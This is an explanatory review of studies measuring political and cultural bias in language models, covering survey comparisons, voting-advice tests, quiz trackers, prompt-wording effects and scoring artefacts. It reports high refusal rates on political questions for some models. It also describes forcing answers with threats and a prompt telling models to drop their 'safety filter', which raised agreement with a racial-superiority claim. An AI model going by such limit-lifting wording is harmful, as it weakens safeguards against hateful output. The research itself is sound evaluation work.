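The most detailed recent comparison comes from Ghent University. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected 47 questions on values and opinions and put each one 20 times to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. (One Mistral model counts twice, at two reasoning settings.)

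Their reference point is the individual respondent. For person p, model m and a question with R options, the score is

1 − |aₚ − aₘ|/R

where aₚ is the person's answer and aₘ is the answer the model gave most often. Averaging over questions gives a score for each pair of person and model. Because every respondent has a score, the researchers could test whether people's country or their social position better explains how closely models match them.

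Across the ten models, answers best matched those of people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and least matched those of people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Sweden had the highest score and Bulgaria the lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little less than half a step on a question with five options. On average, then, the models' answers are somewhat closer to Swedes' answers than to Bulgarians', but not far from either.

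Across the whole sample, models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. People who lived comfortably on their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest to manage. Religion made a larger difference, as Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Wightman and colleagues think this difference may come partly from questions about gender equality and gay rights, which most models either refuse to answer or answer in support of equal rights.

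Santurkar and colleagues had found the same pattern for education and income among Americans three years earlier, with different models and a different score. The pattern for age was different. In 2023 all the models matched older Americans poorly, but in the European comparison some models matched older people better and others matched younger people better.

The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, so differences in population make-up do not explain them. For each model, a person's country alone predicted their score at least about as well as all 15 social characteristics together. But country mattered much less for most of the models on the 21 items from Schwartz's value questionnaire, which are more abstract. The answer to "whose values does this model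 share?" can therefore depend on whether "values" includes opinions about the European Union and climate policy.

The study is less useful for ranking the models. Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 tended to choose the middle of the scale. On a five-point question, the middle answer is at most two steps from anyone's answer, so it scores at least 0.6, while an answer at either end can score as low as 0.2. The researchers concluded that people's own tendency to give extreme or moderate answers explains only part of the gaps between groups.

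Refusals also limit the comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21 per cent of the time and Mistral Large less than 1 per cent. To compare all the models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the scores leave out some of the questions on which a lean would matter most. The researchers also asked every question only in English and in only one wording.

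### Parties as the reference point

Before elections, many European media outlets publish questionnaires that candidates fill in, so that voters can see who agrees with them. Researchers can compare a model's answers with the candidates' to place it among real parties. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release, describes one such study from February and March 2026. The study tested several models, including ones from the ChatGPT and Gemini families, on Danish questionnaires from the 2022 and 2026 elections. All of them were at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

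The researchers also invented voters, gave them real candidates' answers as their opinions, and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the economic right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a large centre-right party, as a first choice. A general lean to the left would not produce this pattern, so a model's own position poorly predicts which parties it will recommend.

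A German study found a different tilt. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. It compared the answers with a simple formula that picks the party with the closest positions, giving more weight to the issues a person cares about. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the economically left-wing Die Linke or BSW. Even so, most respondents would have ended up with a party closer to their views by following Gemini's advice than by choosing for themselves. The benefit was greatest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education.

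A model can also look centrist in one country and left-wing in another. Researchers in Sweden compared texts by six models with the positions of the Swedish parties. Every model except Grok was usually near the middle, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Because the researchers analysed texts instead of questionnaire answers, the method may explain some of the difference from the Danish result. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) has models predict votes in parliament and compares the results with the official record of how parties voted, which avoids relying on what politicians tell a newspaper before an election.

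### Quizzes and public trackers

Political quizzes are the easiest tests to run, and their results reach the public most often. They measure bias against a scale that the quiz's designers drew up. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports tests of seven chatbots on the Political Compass Test and Pew's Political Typology Quiz. The Pew quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into types found in the US population, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times in new conversations and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused to choose an option, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

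The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly leaned left, as they had in earlier studies and in a Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. When Sonnet 4.5 chose an option, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the user insisted.

Two of the seven chatbots came from conservative social media companies. Arya, from Gab, was the most conservative on both quizzes, but gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 per cent of the questions. Truth Search, from Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz, so its maker seems to have changed its sources more than its answers.

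Grok's results are the most useful for judging the quizzes themselves. On the Political Compass Test, it had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Reporting either result alone would have misled readers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) likewise calls political bias in models "instrument-dependent".

Maxim Lott, a television producer, runs TrackingAI, a website that gives the Political Compass Test to many chatbots every day and publishes every answer. Visitors can notice when an update changes a model's politics. The models must choose one of the test's four options, and if one refuses ten times, the site scores it on the last answer it gave. A model that has stopped answering political questions can therefore keep its predecessor's score.

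On this tracker, every model except one release of Grok has scored left of centre on both economic and social questions, according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Models from the same company can score very differently. At the time of the post, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 was the furthest left, while its older GPT-4o was one of the most moderate. The post also notes that the quiz's centre may not match the centre of any country's politics, so the scores are better for comparing models, or versions of one model, than for deciding which is neutral.

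A second tracker, Trakkr (2026), asked six models 61 questions of its own, 12 times each, with web search off. It plots all 12 results for each model instead of a single point, so readers can see whether two models differ by more than each one varies between runs. Most of the six leaned the same way, by different amounts.

Turning off web search can greatly change a survey's results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that when researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 US midterm races, Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and a GPT model chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Grok's searches had often turned up conservative sources, so its preference for Republicans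 may come as much from the pages it found as from its training.

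## Do the answers survive a change of wording, order or format?

Grok's answers changed when it searched the web, which is unsurprising because the searches gave it new material. But a model's answers can also change when a researcher keeps the substance of a question and only swaps a word for a synonym, reverses the order of the options, or asks for a paragraph instead of a choice from a list. If such changes shift a score a lot, the score reflects the prompt as much as the model.

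### One quiz, asked in several ways

Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that the problem can be large. They reviewed twelve earlier articles on the Political Compass Test, and only three had tested anything beyond repeating the same prompt. One of those three found that GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the researchers negated the statements. Röttger and colleagues changed the test one feature at a time.

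The researchers began by removing the instruction to choose an option, which most earlier articles had used. Without it, four of the ten models, Zephyr and three GPT versions, never chose one. A version of Mistral 7B chose most often, for 76 per cent of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies with no choice, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

The researchers next tried four ways of forcing a choice. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the harshest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 versions almost never chose an option. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when threats were added, while one Mistral version answered every time. "Forced choice" therefore covers several procedures, and their wording determines which models' answers appear in the results.

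To test rewording, the researchers kept the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and wrote ten versions of the opening question. Each axis of the Political Compass runs from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for left and libertarian. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" each statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) when "perceive" replaced "perspective" in the prompt, so it looked further left but less libertarian. These differences were larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's 2020 chart.

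Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14. This count is strict, because one odd answer out of ten counts as a contradiction.

Finally, the researchers removed the answer options and had the models write pieces such as blog posts or opinion articles, taking a clear stance on each statement. They compared each model's most common stance across ten such prompts with its most common stance in the multiple-choice version. GPT-3.5 reversed its stance on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. GPT-3.5 also took both sides of 13 statements depending on the writing prompt. Wright and colleagues also found differences between closed and open answers.

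### Three hundred versions at once

Both of those models are old and one is small. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran a much larger test on eight newer open models from two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They varied eight features of the prompt:

- the language (14 of them)
- the introductory text, if any
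- the wording of the instruction
- whether the question or the options came first
- the style of the answer labels, such as capital letters or numbers
- the order of the options and labels
- the length of the persona description, in the runs that used a persona
- the wording of that description

These features allow 134,400 combinations. The researchers chose 300 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of trials evenly over the settings of every feature. They tested each combination on all 62 statements and read the model's probabilities for the four options instead of sampling a reply. They also ran every model at three levels of numerical precision, since people often reduce the precision of open models to run them on cheaper hardware.

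Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction, the style of the labels and the order of the options also mattered, while compression mattered least. Slovenian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German did, and changing the language mostly shifted all of a model's personas without changing their relative positions. Debevc and colleagues therefore attribute the shifts to translation and to how models process each language, and do not take them as evidence that a model has a separate political outlook in each language.

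The 2026 shift of 0.8 points is smaller than GPT-3.5's 2024 jump of about three, but this does not show that newer models are steadier. The 2026 figure is a typical shift, while the 2024 figure is the gap between the two most distant of ten wordings.

Letting a model answer in its own words before it chooses an option can matter more than the language of the prompt. The researchers had the models answer in free text and then say which option matched. When the Qwen models also reasoned before replying, their scores were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than in the direct version. Only 12 prompts per model matched closely enough for this comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

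Throughout, the larger models without a persona still landed on the libertarian left on average. To check that this was not an accident of how the answers were added up, Debevc and colleagues counted how many individual answers pointed that way. A model that ignored the statements would get 50 per cent. The largest Gemma model reached 71 per cent on economic statements and 70 per cent on social ones. The lean is real on this test, but nearly a third of that model's answers go against it.

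### Flaws in the scoring

The Political Compass website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc and colleagues worked it out by submitting 372 randomly completed questionnaires and recording the resulting coordinates. Their formula predicted the coordinates of questionnaires they had not used to derive it to within about 0.003 points.

Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one. The remaining statement, about restricting multinationals that create monopolies, counts towards neither. The website partly makes up for the imbalance by giving economic statements more weight. Changing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. Because an economic score depends on fewer, more heavily weighted answers, random answering spreads it 1.6 times as widely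 as a social score.

Scores near the centre of the chart are also ambiguous, since they may not reflect moderate views. A model that answers at random scores close to (0, 0) on average, and so does one that always picks the same label or position, once researchers average over reversed orders. The smallest Gemma model sat near the centre, and exactly half of its answers pointed left, so it was apparently not responding to the statements at all. Larger models may therefore score further from the centre partly because they respond to what the statements mean, and not because their politics are stronger.

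### No room for neutrality

Leaving out a neutral option can make a faint preference look firm. A model might give "it depends" a probability of 0.90, "agree" 0.06 and "disagree" 0.04. Without "it depends", the other two probabilities rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. At a temperature of zero, the model then answers "agree" every time, though that answer had a probability of only 0.06 when the neutral option was available.

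*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that forcing models to choose an answer may explain the left lean in earlier studies. The model it tested gave balanced replies to all 84 prompts, and the paper suggests that forced answers merely happen to match positions the quizzes count as progressive. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) similarly argues that a model that would tell a real user it holds no opinions has to pick an answer on a questionnaire, and the researcher records it as a preference.

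This is a good reason to distrust the strength of the lean in forced answers, but it doesn't explain the direction. If the leftover probabilities were only noise, models from different companies would lean in different directions, but most lean the same way. Aldahoul and colleagues found more liberal than conservative replies to real users' questions, which didn't force a choice. Forcing a choice probably exaggerates a lean the models already have.

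### How agreeing with everything becomes a political position

People tend to agree with statements in surveys whatever the statements are about. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and an estimate cited by Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, puts the effect at around 10 per cent. A respondent with this habit gets a political score from the wording of the questionnaire alone. Here is an invented scale with four statements, where a left-wing answer counts −1 and a right-wing answer +1:

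| Statement | Agrees with everything | Disagrees with everything | Consistent left-winger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich should pay more tax. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The state should own the railways. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trade unions need more power. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Private firms run hospitals better. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **+2** | **−4** |

The respondent who agrees with everything looks moderately left-wing because three of the four statements are left-wing. Adding the opposite of each statement would bring the first two totals to zero and the left-winger's to −8.

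The Political Compass Test has this problem on its social axis. Agreement counts in one direction for 31 social statements and in the other for 12, so if a model gives the same answer to all of them, 19 are left uncancelled. Each extreme answer moves the social score about 0.235 points from the middle, so 19 of them move it about 4.5 points. Under the reconstructed scoring, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", ends up 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. It scores zero on the economic axis, because agreement counts as left for nine statements and as right for the other nine.

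The wording of the statements also makes it harder to interpret the 2024 finding by Röttger and colleagues that their models became more libertarian in essays. On social statements, 85 per cent of GPT-3.5's changes went that way. But every reversal of a majority stance went from agreement to disagreement, so its political direction depended entirely on how the test had worded the statement. A model that rejected more claims when writing essays would produce a similar shift without any change in its politics.

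### Do models agree too readily?

Only some answers survive such changes. When Dorner and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory–2 to three models in 2023, the models agreed both with items that indicate a trait and with items that indicate its absence, with a bias of up to 1.5 scale points, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) extended this check to 56 models. It scored each trait once from the items where agreement indicates the trait and once from those where disagreement does. The two scores should match if a model has the trait. The paper concludes that habits of answering, rather than traits, produce most of the apparent consistency in models' replies, and not only in small models.

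Braun's own experiment suggests the opposite. Five models classified legal texts, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. In English, all five gave the negative answer 31 to 203 per cent more often in the yes/no version. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

The counts better fit a different explanation, which is that the models rejected the statement more often than when they saw both labels, even when that meant answering "yes". When the question began "Do you disagree that…", GPT-4o answered "yes" 1,918 times out of 3,394, although it had chosen the negative label only 1,265 times when it saw both. The other four models changed in the same direction. The positive label always came first in the two-label version, which may have inflated its share. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Questions about legal texts also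 have right answers, so the result may not carry over to opinions.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", so no single correction will work for every model. Prompts can also change how readily a model agrees. In one of their introductory texts, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In free-text replies, this raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement with a claim that astrology is accurate by 1.2.

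A model's habit of favouring one answer, whatever the question, is easy to mistake for a political leaning. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, nine models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. If most of the proposals had been progressive, both models would have looked conservative. The paper interprets their votes as aversion to change, but a preference for answering "no" would produce the same result.

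The remedy is to ask about both sides. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey and had GPT-4 write two further versions of each, a paraphrase and a statement from the other side of politics. They put all three versions to 11 models in ten different ways and collected 88,110 replies. For each side of politics, they subtracted the share of replies that disagreed with its statements from the share that agreed:

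B = P(agree) − P(disagree)

The overall score is (B_right − B_left)/2, which runs from −1 for left to 1 for right. A model that agrees with everything has B_right = B_left = 1 and scores 0, as does a model that always stays neutral. A model that consistently gives left-wing answers has B_left = 1 and B_right = −1, and scores −1.

The left lean remained after this correction, mostly in free-text answers. The models post-trained as assistants generally leaned left, though GPT-4 was close to the centre and no model was clearly on the right. However, GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass statements than on the World Values Survey statements. Faulborn and colleagues attribute this to the Political Compass's loaded and irrelevant items, including one about astrology.

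The choice of statements can also change the result. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, and also that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. A person could hold both views, but a questionnaire with only one of these statements would have placed the model firmly on one side.

### The evidence that models are fairly consistent

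*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) cites decades of research showing that people's answers also depend on the wording of questions, their order, and the interviewer. Pollsters check for such effects by giving different wordings to different parts of a sample. Röttger and colleagues accept that people's answers shift but consider the instability of models "clearly much more extreme", though they did not test any people.

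*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tests models on about 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, which GPT-4 wrote and translated. The questions cover more than 300 topics, some controversial, such as euthanasia, and others not, such as Thanksgiving. The paper's measure of inconsistency is 0 if a model gives each answer the same probability every time. For questions with two answers, it reaches about 0.46 if the model keeps switching completely from one to the other.

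On related questions about the same controversial US topic, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for a group of 84 people (lower is more consistent). Large models were also fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, and somewhat less so between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. But Llama 3's consistency varied widely by topic, with a score of about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. Models with only pre-training were more consistent than the assistants built from them, and just as consistent on euthanasia as on other topics.

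The comparison with people favors the models. The researchers recorded each person's answer as a definite choice, so a change of mind counted as a complete switch, but for models they used probabilities. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, its most likely answer has reversed, but the measure changes only slightly.

Much of the disagreement with Röttger and colleagues arises because the two teams tested different models and measured consistency differently. Moore and colleagues draw their conclusion from models with at least 34 billion parameters, while Röttger and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion. Moore's team also averaged over all the answers, while Röttger's team counted every statement on which a model contradicted itself even once. Both can be right, because a model may answer most questions consistently but change its answers to the contested ones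 that fill a political quiz.

More recent work suggests that option order is now a bigger problem than wording. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), four open models had an average consistency score of 0.91 when the researchers paraphrased a question, but 0.41 when they changed the order of the options. The lowest scores came from opinion and value questions, including those from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Some models also favour a particular label, such as the letter A, whichever option it marks.

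An average score may be trustworthy even when the answer to any one question is not. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversed the options on closed questions and found that models' average scores hardly changed. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.93. This may not contradict the earlier finding, because individual answers can flip in both directions without moving an average over many questions, and the two papers tested different models.

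GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed on the libertarian left of the political compass under all ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues tried, though their coordinates moved by several points. Models without post-training are less reliable. Faulborn and colleagues found that one version of Llama 2 leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". It is usually safe to describe an assistant as left of centre on this test, but not to rank two models whose scores are a point apart.

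### Thirty days of judging presidents

Most of these experiments used open models through a programming interface. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested current chatbots through the websites that ordinary users see. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 (at two levels of effort) scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations. They scored each action from −5 to +5 by how much it would harm or help Americans over 50 years, with 0 meaning no material effect.

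The judgments were steady. On average, 94 per cent of the scores for an action were within one point of its median. When two different set-ups scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only about 4 per cent of comparisons. Two runs of the same Claude set-up disagreed in sign in less than 1 per cent of comparisons, and two runs of Gemini in almost 4 per cent. All five set-ups ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

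The order of the 40 actions changed daily but was the same for both runs within a day. Scores differed more between consecutive days than within the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points on an 11-point scale. Vasilyev attributes most of this small increase to the new order.

These results suggest that current chatbots are steadier than the models of 2024, but they don't prove it. Vasilyev used a single English prompt, so the study didn't test changes of wording, format or language, which moved scores most in the earlier studies. The prompt also explained in detail what each score meant, so the chatbots had less to interpret than they would with a bare statement such as "all authority should be questioned". It named the administration behind each action, so the scores may partly reflect the president's name. The chatbots may also share the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show that their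 judgments are correct.

The largest shifts came from the companies. When Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service halfway through the month, the average size of the model's scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its stated confidence dropped by more than a point on a five-point scale. Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At the higher effort setting, 14 per cent of its scores for the presidential actions were zero on those days, compared with 2.5 per cent on the other days before the release. Nothing on the website indicated a change, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. A survey run only on those days would have made Opus 5 look more neutral than it was for the rest of the month.

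## Does answering like a group mean representing that group?

Even when a model answers consistently, that doesn't establish whose opinions its answers resemble, or why. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of davinci, an OpenAI model with only pre-training, were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. This resemblance doesn't by itself show that the model absorbed these people's views from its training text, or that it represents them better than it represents other Americans. Either conclusion requires, at least, that the model respond to what the questions ask. The model should also resemble the group on questions outside the survey, and combine its answers as the group's members do.

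### How a random answerer can resemble someone

In a hypothetical survey, two groups of people answer a question with four ordered options. The first group is divided, with 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent of its members choosing the four options. The second mostly agrees, with 70, 20, 5 and 5 per cent. A model answers the same question at random, so it chooses each option 25 per cent of the time.

The alignment formula from OpinionQA compares running totals of the answer shares. The model's totals differ from the divided group's by 0.05 after each of the first three options, so alignment is 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95. The model's totals differ from the united group's by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20, so alignment is 1 − 1.05/3 = 0.65.

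The model looks far more like the divided group, though it has no view. The 0.30 gap comes entirely from how the two groups answered. Real surveys average over hundreds of questions, which makes the gaps smaller, but the gaps researchers interpret are also small. Among the income and ideology groups reported for davinci, the highest and lowest scores were only 0.03 apart.

### Forty-three models take the US census

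In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter.

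The questions are about personal facts, such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income, which a model doesn't have. They are still useful for testing the method because the Bureau's data cover about 3.2 million people and the spread of answers varies a lot between questions. For example, answers about sex are split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

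The models with only pre-training hardly reflected that variation. How evenly a model spread its probability across the options depended mostly on its size and very little on the question. The main cause was a bias towards whichever option was labelled A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this A-bias by putting the options in every order, taking the share the model gave to A, and subtracting the share an unbiased model would give it (a quarter, if there are four options). All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and post-training did not remove it.

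For some of the models, the researchers also shuffled the letters separately from the positions, and the letter usually mattered more than the position. They suspected that the models gave "A" extra probability because so many English sentences begin with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common opening word, the small models switched to favouring "I". Using rarer opening letters such as R, S and N weakened the letter bias somewhat, but the models then favoured particular positions more.

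The standard remedy is to ask the question in every order and average the answers. The paper illustrates this with the question about giving birth. When "yes" came first, A ("yes") had a probability of 0.82 and B ("no") 0.11. When "no" came first, A ("no") had 0.80 and B ("yes") 0.15. After rescaling and averaging, "yes" gets 52 per cent, close to an even split.

After the researchers averaged over the order of the answer choices, the pre-trained models' answers were spread almost evenly on every question, whatever the model's size. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but not consistently in the direction of the census. Overall, every model's answers were closer to random answers than to those of the US population or any of the 50 states. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census than to random answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

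The more evenly a state's residents spread their answers, the closer every model came to them, which explains why the models seemed to resemble particular states. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship with the opinion questions that Santurkar and Durmus had used, and it accounts for several of the 2023 results. In the Pew polls, moderates had the most evenly spread answers of any ideology group, and people on low incomes had the most evenly spread answers of any income group. People over 65 had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, as did widowed people among the marital status groups. The pattern for age is enough to explain why all nine models in OpinionQA matched older people badly, without reference to who rated the models' replies.

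The paper suggests that the shift towards liberal and wealthy Americans after training on human feedback could be an artefact too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Text-davinci-003 put almost all its probability on a single option, so it was not answering at random. The researchers could not afford to run the opinion polls on OpenAI's models, so they could not check whether text-davinci-003 kept its lean when the answer options were shuffled. The left lean that Faulborn and colleagues found in free-text answers also can't come from a preference for a particular answer letter.

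### Does this still apply to newer models?

Most of the 43 models are old, and many are small. The paper notes that models above 70 billion parameters are an exception, because post-training did bring their answers closer to the census.

Order bias seems to have shrunk since then, though unevenly. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), whose models include GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that listing an answer first made models choose it only 2.1 percentage points more often. For 83 per cent of question-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws, 12 of which had the options in reverse order. GPT-5 mini was the main exception, as its answers to yes/no follow-up questions shifted by as much as 23 points towards the option listed last.

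Models also differ in which letter they choose most often. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A for 35 per cent of the questions and D for 16 per cent, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often. A correction for A-bias alone would therefore fix LLaMA-30B but not GPT-3.5.

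Reading answers from letter probabilities is itself part of the problem. Ahnert and colleagues reversed and relabelled the options in political surveys and measured how well a model's answers agreed across the versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, answers read from first-token probabilities scored 0.27. When the same models had to write out one of the valid options, they scored 0.74.

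In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer 59 Pew questions on economics in free text, as if in an interview, instead of choosing from set options. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's categories. They tested three recent open models, each with and without post-training, and compared the results with those of the US public and of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

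The pre-trained versions did better than a random answerer in 20 of 21 comparisons when the distance measure accounted for the order of the options, but in only 11 of 21 when it ignored the order. They also reproduced much of the pattern of which groups differ most from each other, although the differences were about 30 per cent too small. So these models had learned something about group opinion that letter probabilities might have hidden. Two of the three post-trained versions did worse on average than random answers, and all three roughly doubled the differences between groups.

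The ranking mostly reversed when the researchers asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, instead of answering as a member of the group. Post-trained models were generally better at this, and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, had less than half the error of a random answerer. A model can therefore estimate a group's opinions well without answering as the group does. For example, a company may find a model's estimate of what older voters think of a tax useful, even if the model's own answers to the poll are nothing like theirs.

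### Three assumptions about culture

Studies that compare models with whole countries face the same difficulty and some others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identified three assumptions behind claims that a model is aligned with a culture, and tested each on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Their first assumption is stability, meaning that the alignment is a property of the model and not of the test's format. The researchers gave the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, varying whether the options were listed in ascending or descending order and whether the models had to answer with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

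They also tested stability with a task that never mentions values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the researchers asked the models which applicant they preferred. They then changed the rating scale, the role the model played, whether it had to give reasons, and whether it compared the two letters or rated them separately. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and 14 of the 24 effects were statistically significant. Preferences about hierarchy barely changed, while those about long-term thinking changed a great deal when the model had to give reasons.

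The second assumption, which Khan and colleagues call extrapolability, is that a model close to a culture on some issues will be close to it on others. The models answered a 24-question survey on six cultural dimensions as if they were people from each of 65 countries. The researchers sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then repeated this with every smaller set of dimensions and checked whether the same countries stayed together. Agreement with the original clusters was close to chance with only one or two dimensions, and it rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, only with most of the dimensions.

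But real survey data from those countries gave much the same result. Even for people, a few dimensions predict little about the rest, so the inference would be wrong even if the models were perfectly coherent. The test is also indirect, because each model played only 13 of the 65 countries, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries. OpinionQA offers more direct evidence, since the group that text-davinci-003 most resembled overall was often not the group it most resembled on a particular topic.

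The third assumption is steerability, meaning that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given country do. Khan and colleagues tried an existing prompt for 15 countries, and then one that software had optimised using half of the questions and people's real answers to them. With the first prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from those of the country they were imitating as different countries' answers were from each other. With the optimised prompt, they were still 1.94 times as far, so another country's real answers were, on average, a closer match than the model's.

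These ratios probably make the models look worse than they are, because a country's figure sums up many people, while a model at temperature zero gives one answer to each question. One real Nigerian might also be far from the national figures. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 shows how much the results depend on the prompt. Newer models may do better. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on ten World Values Survey questions for 40 countries. The models were accurate about where countries stand but unreliable about how their values had changed.

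In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers stayed near the middle of the scales whichever country the prompt named. India looked like the best-matched country only because its survey results are close to the average of all 20, an illusion much like the one with evenly spread answers.

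To correct for this, they divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from the country. A model that ignored the prompt and always gave the global average would score about 1 for every country. The United States scored 1.99, far above the rest, so average answers don't fully explain the models' closeness to American values. India fell to 1.02. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so the global average would have been a better guess than the models' attempts to play someone from those countries.

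### Do the answers hang together?

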